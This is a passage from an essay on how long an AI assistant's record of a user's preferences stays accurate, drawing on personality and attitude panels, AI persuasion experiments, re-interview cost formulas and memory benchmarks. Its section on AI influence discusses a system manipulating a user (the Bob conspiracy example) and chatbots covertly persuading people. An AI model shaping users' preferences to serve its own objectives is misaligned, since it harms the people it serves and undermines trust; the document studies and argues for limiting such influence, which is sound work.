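Every row has the same people, questions and interval. Personality hardly changes in 13 days, so nearly all of the difference between the three-week and ten-week half-lives comes from averaging.

Henry and colleagues also cite a two-year study of 214 people that used the same questionnaire but covered only three of the broad traits and their facets. The broad traits had correlations of .80, .75 and .74, an average of .76, and the median for the facets was .69. Dividing each figure by the corresponding 13-day correlation gives .87 for both the traits and the facets. On these figures, the broad traits lasted no longer than their facets, and their uncorrected correlations were higher only because their scores contained less noise. The corrected figure gives a horizon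 of 3.2 years with no stable share and 3.4 years with a stable share of .5, close to the German panel's.

Some very specific habits may really change faster than broad traits. In another study that Henry and colleagues cite, single questions had an average correlation of .56 over seven months, and broad traits had one of .85. Dividing these by the 13-day figures gives .86 and .97. But the seven-month study used a 200-question version with other participants, so the comparison is rough.

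If researchers measured each personality trait with a single question, traits would look about as unreliable as political opinions. Fluctuation and error made up about 35% of the variance in answers to a single personality question over 13 days, compared with 22% to 37% in the long surveys of attitudes.

Asking more questions doesn't always make a measure more reliable, though. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures of risk preference with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one. But most of the behavioural tasks had many trials and were still far less reliable than the self-descriptions, most of which had only one question.

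Correcting for noise with internal consistency can also mislead, as it did with the scores for tradition. Henry and colleagues found an internal consistency of .54 for unconventionality but a 13-day retest correlation of .78. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) describes a self-interest scale with a correlation of .65 over four years and an internal consistency of .70. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a latent correlation of .93 and a horizon of 12 years. If the scale's short-term retest reliability were .81, like that of the personality facets, the horizon would be 4 years.

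### Comparing domains in the same people

Studies that measured several domains in the same people avoid some of these problems, because the participants' ages, the interval and the people who dropped out are the same for each domain. Atherton and colleagues measured traits and life goals in 251 people and corrected both measures for random error. Thalmayer and colleagues surveyed 864 US adults up to four times, about a year apart. They compared six personality traits with eight scales of what they call ethics-relevant values, which cover how people weigh their own interests against those of others. Lake and colleagues' study of Australian adults, described in the section on values, provides a third comparison.

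| Compared with traits | Interval | Traits | Other domain | Corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life goals | 4 years | .68 | .63 | Yes |
| Life goals | 22 years | .55 | .49 | Yes |
| Ethics-relevant values | 1 year | .76 to .88 | .69 to .82 | No |
| Ethics-relevant values | 3 years | .68 to .84 | .54 to .75 | No |
| Schwartz's values | 2 years | .75 | .55 | No |

Traits lasted longer than life goals over both intervals, but their half-life was only about a fifth longer. Stability varied more within each domain than between the domain averages. Over the 22 years, religious goals had a latent correlation of .63, about the same as extraversion's .62, and family goals (.58) were more stable than neuroticism (.46). The specific goal or trait an assistant has recorded is therefore a better guide to how long the record will stay accurate than its domain is.

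The comparisons with values are harder to interpret because nobody corrected them for measurement error, and the value scales were mostly shorter. Thalmayer and colleagues measured most values with four to six questions each, but used an average of ten for each of the six traits. In the Australian study, the .20 gap would disappear if the value scores were 73% as reliable as the trait scores (.65 compared with .88, for example), which is possible for short scales.

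Thalmayer and colleagues report correlations over both one and three years, which allows a rough correction. Dividing the three-year correlation by the one-year one leaves the change over the two years in between. If change continues at that rate, the horizons are:

| Scale | Type | 1 year | 3 years | Horizon at .8, no stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Trait | .88 | .84 | 9.6 years† |
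| Materialism | Value | .82 | .75 | 5.0 years† |
| Honesty and propriety | Trait | .76 | .68 | 4.0 years† |
| Horizontal individualism | Value | At least .69 | .54 | At most 1.8 years† |

Materialism's horizon falls between those of the two traits, so in this study traits don't all have longer horizons than values. The estimates are sensitive to the correlations used. If the three-year correlation for materialism had been .77, its horizon would have been 7.1 years. The estimates may also be too long, because this method counts any change that fades within the first year as error.

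Horizontal individualism, which means valuing autonomy among people one sees as equals, is the closest of the eight scales to Nadia's preference for independence. It was also the least stable over three years, so that preference may be among the first parts of her record to go out of date, even though the theory of values predicts it will outlast the rest. The evidence comes from a single four-question scale, so an assistant shouldn't rely on it heavily.

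In *Do core motives differ from broad personality trait dimensions in their changeability*, Kandler, Overlander and Bleidorn used self-reports and ratings by other people to compare traits with core motives, such as growth and self-protection, in 3,150 people over three waves. They found only marginal differences in how much the two changed. Together, all these studies suggest that traits are slightly more stable than goals and values, but the difference is too small to justify a separate schedule for each domain.

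### A test with AI personas

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, come closest to testing old records directly. They built AI personas from answers people gave before 2023 in the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households, and compared the personas' predictions with the same people's later answers. For each of two prediction tasks, they sampled 500 people and tried three language models with different amounts of personal information.

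When models predicted answers to the panel's recurring surveys, a model with no personal information matched 48% of answers. The best persona with only background facts, such as age and household, matched 51.5%, and the best one that also included earlier answers matched 53.6%. Adding years of survey answers to the background facts therefore improved accuracy by about two percentage points.

The personas did best on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and worst on social integration and leisure, and on personality. These results measure how well the personas reproduced the spread of answers in a group, not each person's own answers, so they don't show how long a record of each domain stays accurate. If half of a group says yes and half says no, personas that get every person wrong would still reproduce that split exactly.

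The test also had no old answer that could have become stale, because in both tasks the personas saw earlier answers to some surveys and had to predict answers to different ones. A persona might have had to predict how outgoing someone was from what they once said about holidays or energy use. A wrong prediction could mean that the person had changed, that the model had inferred poorly, or that the person would have answered differently a week later.

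Jia and colleagues had no short-term retest, so they couldn't measure how much of the error came from people answering inconsistently. In the US study of interview-based AI simulations, people matched 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks. If the Dutch panel were equally consistent, the best personas would be about 26 points below the achievable accuracy, but we still couldn't tell how much of that gap came from changes in people's preferences.

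Most of the personas' error probably came from poor prediction rather than stale information. Personality was among their worst domains, yet traits are at least as stable as values in most of the comparisons above. If stale information were the main problem, personality should have been one of the easier domains. The form of the questions also mattered a great deal. The personas did better on questions with few possible answers and on those where most people agreed, so some domains may have scored well because their questions were easier.

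*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that age was the main problem. The researchers had AI models predict people's answers during the COVID-19 pandemic and varied what they told the models about the date and current events. For three of the four models, this changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. The relevance of the personal information mattered more. When the models predicted answers about personality, closely related information alone worked nearly as well as everything available, while background facts alone did worse. The Dutch personas may have predicted personality poorly because the earlier surveys contained little about it.

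The LISS panel could support a proper test, because its core surveys repeat the same questions. Researchers could give a model a person's own answer from one, five or ten years earlier and have it predict that person's current answer to the same question. Since the model and the question would stay the same, differences in accuracy would show the effect of the old answer's age. Copying the old answer would provide a baseline, and asking some people again after two weeks would show how much accuracy is possible. If copied answers matched 70% of the time after one year and 62% after ten, for example, the nine extra years would have lowered accuracy by eight percentage points.

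## Whose snapshot ages faster than the average?

Accuracy can fall by eight percentage points over nine years without any individual record ageing slowly. Most people might still give exactly their old answer while a few have changed completely. An average horizon would then be too short for most people and too long for the rest.

### Two towns with the same correlation

In an invented town, 1,000 people rate how much they like hot food, on a questionnaire that makes no errors. Over the next three years, 900 of them don't change at all. The other 100 swap their old liking for a new one, drawn at random from the town's usual spread of scores. The correlation between old and new scores is 1 for the 900 and 0 for the 100, so for the whole town it is

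$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

In a neighbouring town, everyone's taste drifts a little, and the correlation is also .9.

| | 10% change completely | Everyone drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over three years | .90 | .90 |
| People with exactly the same taste | 900 | 0 |
| Median change, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.30 |
| People who moved by more than 1 standard deviation | 48 | 25 |
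| People who moved by more than 2 standard deviations | 16 | 0 |

The correlations match because the average squared change is 0.2 in both towns, and a correlation depends only on that average when the spread of scores stays the same.

If another random 10% change every three years, the correlation falls to .8 after 6.4 years. By then, four-fifths of the records in the first town are still perfect and one-fifth are worthless. A designer who discards all the records then throws away four good ones for each bad one, and has already acted on some of the bad ones for years. In the drifting town, nearly every record is slightly wrong, so renewing them all makes more sense.

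It also matters whether the same people keep changing. If the same 100 people change repeatedly while the other 900 never do, the correlation stays at .9 indefinitely. Statisticians describe this pattern with a mover-stayer model. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (Musta and Vittorietti, 2025) extends it so that potential movers can become stayers as their circumstances change, and applies it to Italian students switching universities. A retest curve that levels off is therefore ambiguous. The German trait panel's stable share of .69 could mean that about two-thirds of what distinguishes each person lasts, or that about two-thirds of people never change.

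### How concentrated is real change?

Real change seems to be more concentrated than it would be if everyone drifted at the same rate, at least in politics. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) estimated how far individuals moved on 40 political measures in four long panels from Germany, Switzerland and the UK. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median movement was 0.14, but 33% of movements were larger than 0.25 and nearly 10% were larger than 0.50. If the movements followed a bell curve with the same median, only 23% would exceed 0.25 and under 2% would exceed 0.50. Part of the excess of large movements probably comes from pooling different questions, since any change on a question with few possible answers is a big jump.

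Hill and Kriesi, in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior* (2001), estimated how many people change their opinions. Swiss citizens gave their views on six measures to cut pollution from cars, four times in just under two years. The researchers fitted a model, based on Converse's idea of non-attitudes, that divides people into three groups. Opinion holders stay on one side throughout, vacillating changers answer afresh each time, and durable changers switch once and stay switched. Depending on the measure, 37% to 58% were opinion holders, 39% to 58% vacillating changers, and only 2% to 8% durable changers.

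On a large rise in petrol prices, the split was 44%, 48% and 8%. A snapshot from the first survey would have stayed right about which side the 44% were on. It would have been a poor guide to the views of the 48% even on the day they answered, and it would have gone out of date for the 8% who were durable changers. No half-life describes any of these people well. The model didn't allow for gradual drift, so it couldn't have detected any, but leaving out the durable changers made it fit worse for five of the six measures.

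### Who changes?

Young adults' snapshots are the most likely to age faster than average. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in attitudes among people aged 18 to 30 than among older adults, and traits are also less stable in youth. Snapshots of people without a college degree may also age faster, since Edelmann and colleagues found more lasting change among them than among graduates in the US.

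Life events are of limited use in predicting whose political views will change. Keskintürk compared people who married, had a first child, lost a spouse through divorce or death, started a first job, became unemployed or retired with similar people who hadn't. Across 240 combinations of event and political measure, the median effect was 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. About 12 effects would be expected to be statistically significant by chance, and 43 were, with a median of 0.03.

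The main exception was starting a first job, after which attitudes to immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction. People with little interest in politics tended to react most. On one measure of trust in other people, they shifted by 0.28 after starting work, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for people more interested in politics.

These are average effects, so they can hide individual change, as a correlation can. If having a child moved half of new parents 0.2 to the left and the other half 0.2 to the right, the average effect would be zero, yet every new parent's snapshot would be wrong. To know whether having a daughter makes Nadia's record less trustworthy, an assistant would need to know whether individual changes vary more among new parents than among other people.

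The direction of personality change is hard to predict. *How people interpret life milestones is tied to how their personalities develop* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study by Lara Oeltjen and Christian Kandler that followed 623 people for four years and covered 21 kinds of life event. Openness fell after the birth of a child, and agreeableness fell after a relationship ended. But some effects appeared only in self-ratings, and others only in ratings by friends or relatives. Effects also depended on whether the person saw the event as good or bad. Older participants generally changed more after certain events than younger ones did, so an older person's record can also go out of date.

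The largest reported effects on values come from events that hit a whole region. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies. The table shows its results for conservation values, such as security, as Hedges' g, the change in the average measured in standard deviations.

| What happened | Change in conservation values | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| War or terrorist attacks | .94 | 3 |
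| Economic events in the region | .79 | 2 |
| Only the passing of time | .46 | 7 |
| Education | .32 | 9 |
| Emigration | .22 | 4 |

The row for passing time is the baseline for the others. Values changed less after emigration or education than they did with time alone, so the review gives no reason to think either event makes a record age faster. Values did change more than the baseline after war and economic upheaval, but that evidence comes from only five samples.

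All the effect estimates may also be too large. The review reports positive figures for all four groups of values, although the circle of values predicts that opposite groups move in opposite directions. Pop and David made no prediction about direction. If they combined the sizes of changes regardless of direction, random variation would have inflated every figure, including the one for time.

A shift of 0.94 standard deviations would make most records from before a war wrong in the same direction, but an assistant's designers would know which users' records to doubt, because those users live in the same place.

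*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses data on 3,712 US households in which the same person described their willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009, after the financial crisis. Despite the crisis, the average barely changed, going from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale. The correlation between people's two answers was only .47, but 59% gave the same answer both times and 7.5% moved by two levels or more.

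Dividing the observed correlation of .47 by .61, the typical reliability of self-described risk preference, gives a latent correlation of .77. The German trait curve gives .86 after two years. The correlation may be lower here because the crisis made some people bolder and others more cautious, or because the question was less reliable than is typical.

Life events affect plans most, so an assistant that learns about Nadia's daughter and new job should doubt its record of her plan for the flat before its record of her politics or values.

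### How long does an AI's influence last?

The horizons in the combined table come mostly from people who had no AI adviser, so they don't account for the chance that an assistant might change Nadia's mind by discussing her savings with her every week.

Several experiments have measured people's views again some time after a conversation with an AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political opinion with a persuasive chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran similar conversations with newer models and with human persuaders, then followed up with 2,782 people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a positive or a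 balanced view of it.

Two other experiments covered less political topics. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative, with a chatbot that tried to change how wrong they considered those acts. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a reflective conversation could make 400 people more willing to accept that they might be wrong.

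| Topic | Wait | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 0.19 points | 0.19 points | About 100% | *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* |
| Moral judgements, made milder | 2 weeks | 0.50 points out of 9 | 0.67 points out of 9 | Over 100% | Teng and colleagues |
| Social media | 3 weeks | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 standard deviations | 60% | Velez and colleagues |
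| UK politics | 1 month | – | – | 36% to 42% | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* |
| UK politics | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points out of 100 | 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues |

Most of the political persuasion wears off, but a small part may last. Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14% of the effect after ten months, whereas almost nothing would remain if it had kept only 39% of its size every month. Their later estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the true share could be from about 3% to 26%. Only 5% of the human persuaders' effect remained, too little to distinguish from zero.

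The moral judgements are weaker evidence of lasting change. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it, but random error also tends to move extreme ratings in those directions on a retest. The ratings it tried to lower started at an average of 7.5, compared with 5.6 in the control condition, so they had further to fall. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but only 47 people came back, and a two-week follow-up is too short to compare with ten months.

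In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues instead let the subject come up naturally. They gave 3,160 US registered voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some users had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved other users' views by 0.36, measured immediately afterwards. These effects correspond to shifting 1% and 21% of people to the chatbot's side on a monthly payment of $1,500.

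The small nudges showed no sign of adding up. Users in the top third for openings in their earlier conversations had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as users in the bottom third, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect either.

This is reassuring about politics but less so about the rest of Nadia's record. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned. By contrast, Nadia's assistant handles her dinners, evenings and savings almost every day, and it decides what she tries as well as what she reads. None of these experiments measured tastes or personal plans.

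One deliberate conversation might still matter compared with natural change. If the 0.36 shift also faded to 14% of its original size, 0.05 standard deviations would remain. The average movement over ten years was 0.07 in the panels studied in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, though that figure may understate individual change.

### Should a change the AI caused count?

One response is to keep the old snapshot whenever the assistant may have changed the person's preferences. Otherwise the assistant can do well by changing what people want, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

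The persuasion experiments strengthen this case, because people were poor judges of what had persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation's effect depended closely on how many checkable claims it contained, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims barely correlated (.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

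People's own reports of learning are hard to rely on. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), self-reported learning closely tracked changes in attitude (a correlation of .85), but what people learned may not have been true. It didn't track changes in behaviour (−.16), so an assistant that updates its record after a persuasive conversation may store a view the person doesn't act on.

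The opposite response is that some of this change is real learning, and that it would be a mistake to ignore it by relying on an old snapshot. If the assistant correctly tells Nadia that the airport has agreed to ban night flights, and she then drops her opposition to the runway, it would be wrong to keep treating her as an opponent. Few people would want an assistant to undo a gain in intellectual humility either.

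Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including being asked about them. If so, there are no original preferences, unaffected by interaction, for a snapshot to preserve. Even the voice interviewer's questions may have shaped Nadia's first answers.

Kanwal and Tran therefore want to limit how a system influences people instead of ruling influence out. One of their limits is reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be everything that happens between the person and the system up to time $T$, and let $\theta_T$ be the person's preferences at the end. The system's behaviour is acceptable only if

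$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back, and $\varepsilon$ is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow.

On its own, this test allows successful manipulation, because once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he is glad the system showed them to him. Giving the earlier Bob a veto has the opposite problem, since he might also reject corrections to his mistaken beliefs. Kanwal and Tran also require that a person's beliefs stay grounded in evidence and that the system stay within limits on manipulation. In Bob's case, preventing manipulation depends almost entirely on those two requirements.

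An assistant has an advantage over a panel survey here because it can keep a transcript. If Nadia changes her mind about the runway after a conversation, someone can check whether she had asked for what the assistant told her and whether it was true. A true answer to her question is a good reason to update the record. If the assistant told her something false, it should correct the claim before treating her new view as a preference.

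A transcript is less useful when the change doesn't depend on a factual claim. Teng and colleagues' chatbot softened harsh moral judgements and hardened mild ones because it was instructed to, and fact-checking the conversations wouldn't settle which judgements to keep. A transcript also doesn't prove that the assistant caused a change. Velez and colleagues compared users with a control group, so they could measure the chatbot's average influence, but not which individuals would have changed their minds anyway.

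## When is it worth asking again?

Asking is the simplest way to find out about a change in someone's preferences, whether it comes from a conversation with an AI, a new job or slow drift. But each question takes some of the user's time, so the assistant has to weigh that against the consequences of acting on an old answer.

### The cost of asking and the cost of waiting

Let $K$ be the cost of one interview and $L$ the yearly cost of acting on a wholly outdated snapshot, both in hours of the user's time. A share $s$ of the snapshot can change, and this share goes out of date at a yearly rate $\lambda$. After $t$ years, the outdated part of the whole snapshot is

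$$s\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t}) \approx s\lambda t$$

The approximation holds while $\lambda t$ is well below 1. If the assistant repeats the interview every $T$ years, the outdated part grows from zero to $s\lambda T$ and averages half of that. The total yearly cost is therefore about

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{L s \lambda T}{2}$$

Asking less often lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, so the best interval is

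$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{L s \lambda}}$$

Suppose a follow-up interview takes Nadia an hour, a wholly outdated record would waste 50 hours of her time a year, 30% of the record can change, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The best interval between interviews is √(2 / 1.5) = 1.15 years, or about 14 months. She would then spend 0.87 hours a year answering questions and lose another 0.87 hours to outdated preferences.

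This treats a fall of .1 in the latent correlation as if a tenth of the record had become useless. That is right if a few people change completely, or if everyone drifts and the harm from an error grows with the square of its size.

The best interval can be much shorter than the staleness horizon, which marks when a record has become poor. With the German panel's estimates for traits (a changing share of .31 with a half-life of 2.3 years) and the same costs, the best interval is 8 months, although the latent correlation takes about three and a half years to fall below .8.

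Stakes can also matter more than stability. In these invented cases, each interview costs an hour:

| Preference | Yearly cost if wholly outdated | Part that goes out of date each year | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's whole record | 50 hours | 3% | 14 months |
| Changes slowly, high stakes | 2,000 hours | 1% | 4 months |
| Changes quickly, low stakes | 5 hours | 20% | 17 months |

The high-stakes preference changes one-twentieth as fast as the low-stakes one, but the assistant should ask about it more than four times as often.

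A designer doesn't need to know the rate of change precisely. If preferences change twice as fast as the designer assumed, the overall loss is only 6% higher than with the best interval, so it matters little whether a domain's horizon is three and a half years or seven. Large errors about stakes matter more. If an outdated record does 100 times as much harm as the designer assumed, the overall loss is five times the minimum.

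### Several readings at the start

The formula assumes that each interview makes the record fully accurate, but answers contain random error. Suppose the error in one interview wastes as much of Nadia's time as having 20% of her record outdated. If each new answer replaces the last one, this adds 10 hours a year no matter how often the assistant asks. Averaging several interviews with independent errors divides those hours by the number of interviews.

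| Schedule | Hours of interviews a year | Total cost in hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One interview every 14 months, replacing the old record | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| Five interviews on different days every 31 months, replacing the old record | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Four interviews at the start, then one every 8 months, averaged with the old record | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The last schedule takes the least time, even counting the four initial hours that the table leaves out. The first four interviews reduce the error to about the level that later ones can maintain. Each later interview gets 27% of the weight, and the existing record keeps 73%.

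*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies a similar weighting to the training of language models. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, learns from pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other, and it treats old and new choices alike. The paper adds a single discount parameter that makes a choice count exponentially less as it gets older. In tests with simulated preference drift, this clearly outperformed methods that ignored the age of the data, and it did no worse when preferences stayed the same. The paper also considers a sliding window, which uses only recent choices.

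The right discount for old answers depends on how noisy they are as well as on how fast preferences change. In Nadia's cheapest schedule, an answer loses half its weight every 18 months, although the changing part of her preferences has a half-life of seven years. If her answers were noisier, the old ones should keep their weight for longer. The discount should also vary within the record. Her old answers about the runway are still evidence of her attitude, but her old statements about wanting the flat should count for nothing once she has dropped that plan.

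### Asking on a fixed calendar

US federal regulations (eCFR) require stockbrokers to keep a record of each customer's income, net worth, employment and investment objectives. The broker must send the customer a copy within 30 days of opening the account and then at least every 36 months, with a request to mark any corrections. If the broker learns that the objectives have changed, it must send an updated copy within 30 days.

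The 36-month interval is close to the 3.6-year horizon for self-described risk preference, probably by coincidence. It looks too long by the interval formula. If checking the copy takes ten minutes and 3% of the record goes out of date each year, 36 months is the best interval only if wholly outdated objectives would harm the customer as much as losing about 1.2 hours a year. That is surely too low for someone's savings. But the formula includes only the customer's time, not brokers' costs. According to the regulator's notice on govinfo, the US government's document archive, firms opposed having to update customer records periodically, and the regulator substantially modified its proposals before adopting them.

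The rule lets the broker show the customer their old answers instead of interviewing them again, and the customer has to object to any that are wrong. This is quick, but it makes it easy to leave an outdated answer in place. The rule also excuses the broker from obtaining information that the customer neglects to provide or update. An assistant that copied this system could go for years without a confirmed answer, so it should at least record which answers the user has confirmed.

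Medicine has more evidence about how preferences change, but no comparable timetable for asking again. Many patients record in advance which treatments they would want near the end of life. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues note in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (2025) that an international consensus recommends reviewing these wishes regularly, but that the evidence doesn't show how often to do so.

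*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews found these wishes stable, but relied on studies that assessed patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional assessment (95% confidence interval 2 to 12).

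Random error could produce the same pattern. Suppose no patient's wishes change, but each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 10% chance of differing from the patient's usual answer. Then 18% of patients would appear to change over two assessments and 52% over seven, an average rise of 7 points per additional assessment. Murali and colleagues also found no association between the length of follow-up and the share of patients who changed, which is hard to explain if lasting changes were accumulating. With only 15 studies, though, they could easily have missed an association.

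Temporary changes in preference still matter when the decision is about treatment today. In several of the studies, changes were associated with health, distress or how well patients understood their prognosis. Someone who has just left hospital may want something different from what they wanted a month ago, even if they later change back. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the need arises, instead of relying on recorded wishes. When the stakes are this high, the best time to ask is just before acting. The record is still useful if the patient is unconscious, and several answers from different days would then be better than one.

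Some treatment wishes seem less stable than others, partly because of how many people share them. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important six aims were to them. The importance of extending life was stable for 61% of them, and the importance of being comfortable for 86%. But each time, 82% to 89% rated comfort as important, compared with 32% to 43% for extending life. If each person's three answers had been unrelated, and the study had counted only whether they rated an aim as important, about 65% would still have looked stable on comfort and 29% on extending life. Allowing for this narrows the gap considerably but doesn't remove it, and many treatment decisions depend on the wish to extend life.

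### Asking after an event

Interviewing Nadia on a fixed schedule would have been a poor way to find out about her new job. If she took the job a month after an interview about her preferences, an assistant that interviewed her every 14 months would keep paying into the flat fund for another 13 months. An assistant that reads her messages could ask her about the flat the week she took the job.

Suppose an event has a probability $p$ of having made a preference outdated, and the next scheduled question is $R$ years away. Asking now saves $pLR$ hours on average, so it is worthwhile if

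$$p > \frac{K}{L R}$$

If saving for an unwanted flat is as bad for Nadia as losing 20 hours a year, and the next interview is seven months away, a one-minute question is worth asking when $p$ is above 0.14%. Nearly any event would exceed that threshold, so the assistant would ask constantly.

One minute is too low a value for $K$. *Why Bother Me Again?* argues that repeated questions and unnecessary confirmations can add up to a lasting burden even when the assistant completes every task correctly. A person who has answered five pointless questions may also ignore the sixth. If $K$ is half an hour for Nadia, the threshold rises to 4.3%. A job forty kilometres away easily raises the chance that her preference about the flat has changed above that, but it probably doesn't do the same for her liking for hot food.

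People also differ in how much they mind being asked, and this can change. The benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?* follows four simulated users over four months. Each has 14 preferences about how an assistant should deal with them, such as when it should act without asking. Of the 56 preferences in total, 18 differ between the user's work and private life. Five of each user's preferences change after an event. For example, a user whose assistant has sent a message too early may want to confirm every message from then on.

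Current memory systems handle these preferences badly. Systems that searched past conversations were no better at choosing the right behaviour than an assistant without memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it also applied preferences in the wrong situations. An assistant may therefore misjudge the drawbacks of asking as well as the benefits.

After an event, an assistant should usually ask whether the person's preferences have changed instead of updating the record automatically. In the human study released with *HorizonBench*, fewer than one in five planned events were followed by large shifts in related preferences, and random error could account for much of that. If an assistant rewrote Nadia's preferences after each such event, most of its changes would probably be wrong.

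### Leaving the system to notice

An assistant wouldn't need to ask again if it could work out from ordinary conversation what had changed. *HorizonBench* tests this with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. The model picks which of five replies best fits what the user wants now. Typically, the user has mentioned a life event without stating the preference that changed because of it.

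All 25 models in the main test did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the user's history.

Changes in preferences account for only a small part of this poor performance. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so the models mostly failed to use preferences of either kind. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

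A test of two newer models shows more directly how much a statement from the user can help. The researchers took 200 questions about changed preferences and varied the information they gave the models.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

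Removing thousands of irrelevant messages didn't help either model, but one sentence from the user raised one model's score by 22 points and the other's by 11. An assistant can often get such a sentence by asking one question. Even after learning about the change, the models chose the wrong reply in 31% to 51% of cases.

People could usually infer the new preference from the event. When three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, the majority picked the right new preference for 87% of 60 questions. But a language model had invented each event together with the new preferences it was supposed to cause. Real events, such as starting a new job, aren't written to change someone's taste in restaurants in a particular way, so real changes are probably harder to infer.

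Better search doesn't solve the problem. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking messages at random (22.1%). Someone can talk about a career change without mentioning the preferences it affects, so a search for those preferences will miss it. For example, a search for "flat" might miss Nadia's message about her new job.

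An old entry in a memory system can also override new evidence because nothing marks it as expired, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works. They found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each belief about a user with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. The system did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks. One was *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether assistants can keep up with changing preferences while ordering deliveries or booking travel, and whether they ask for missing information.

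A status label helps once there is some evidence of a change, but a preference that nobody has mentioned for three years would still be marked as active. If the record also stored when each preference was last confirmed and how quickly it is expected to change, an assistant could recognize that such a preference may be out of date. It could then look for signs of change to decide what to ask about, which requires much less accuracy than working out the new preference. For example, it only has to notice that a new job might matter to ask Nadia whether she still wants the flat.

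### Can people predict their own changes?

If people knew how long their preferences would last, the assistant could ask them at the first interview and use their answers to decide when to ask again. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people expect too little change. In studies of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, they asked some participants how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered.

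This held for personality, for values, and for preferences such as favourite food, music and holidays. People may remember more change than occurred, so for personality the researchers also used a US panel of 3,808 people tested twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the panel's two sets of results scored .52. Compared with people's current personalities, the ones they recalled scored .51 and the ones they predicted scored .65.

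The comparison is less clear than it looks. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the researchers never followed up with participants to check their predictions, and that the panel used a different personality questionnaire. Someone may also expect to change without knowing which way. If Nadia thinks she is equally likely to become more or less outgoing, her best prediction is her present score, even if she is sure she will change.

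Berreby reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a similar point about specific tastes. If each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing within ten years, the best prediction for each one is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one will change is 92%. A person can therefore predict that each favourite will stay the same and still expect some change overall.

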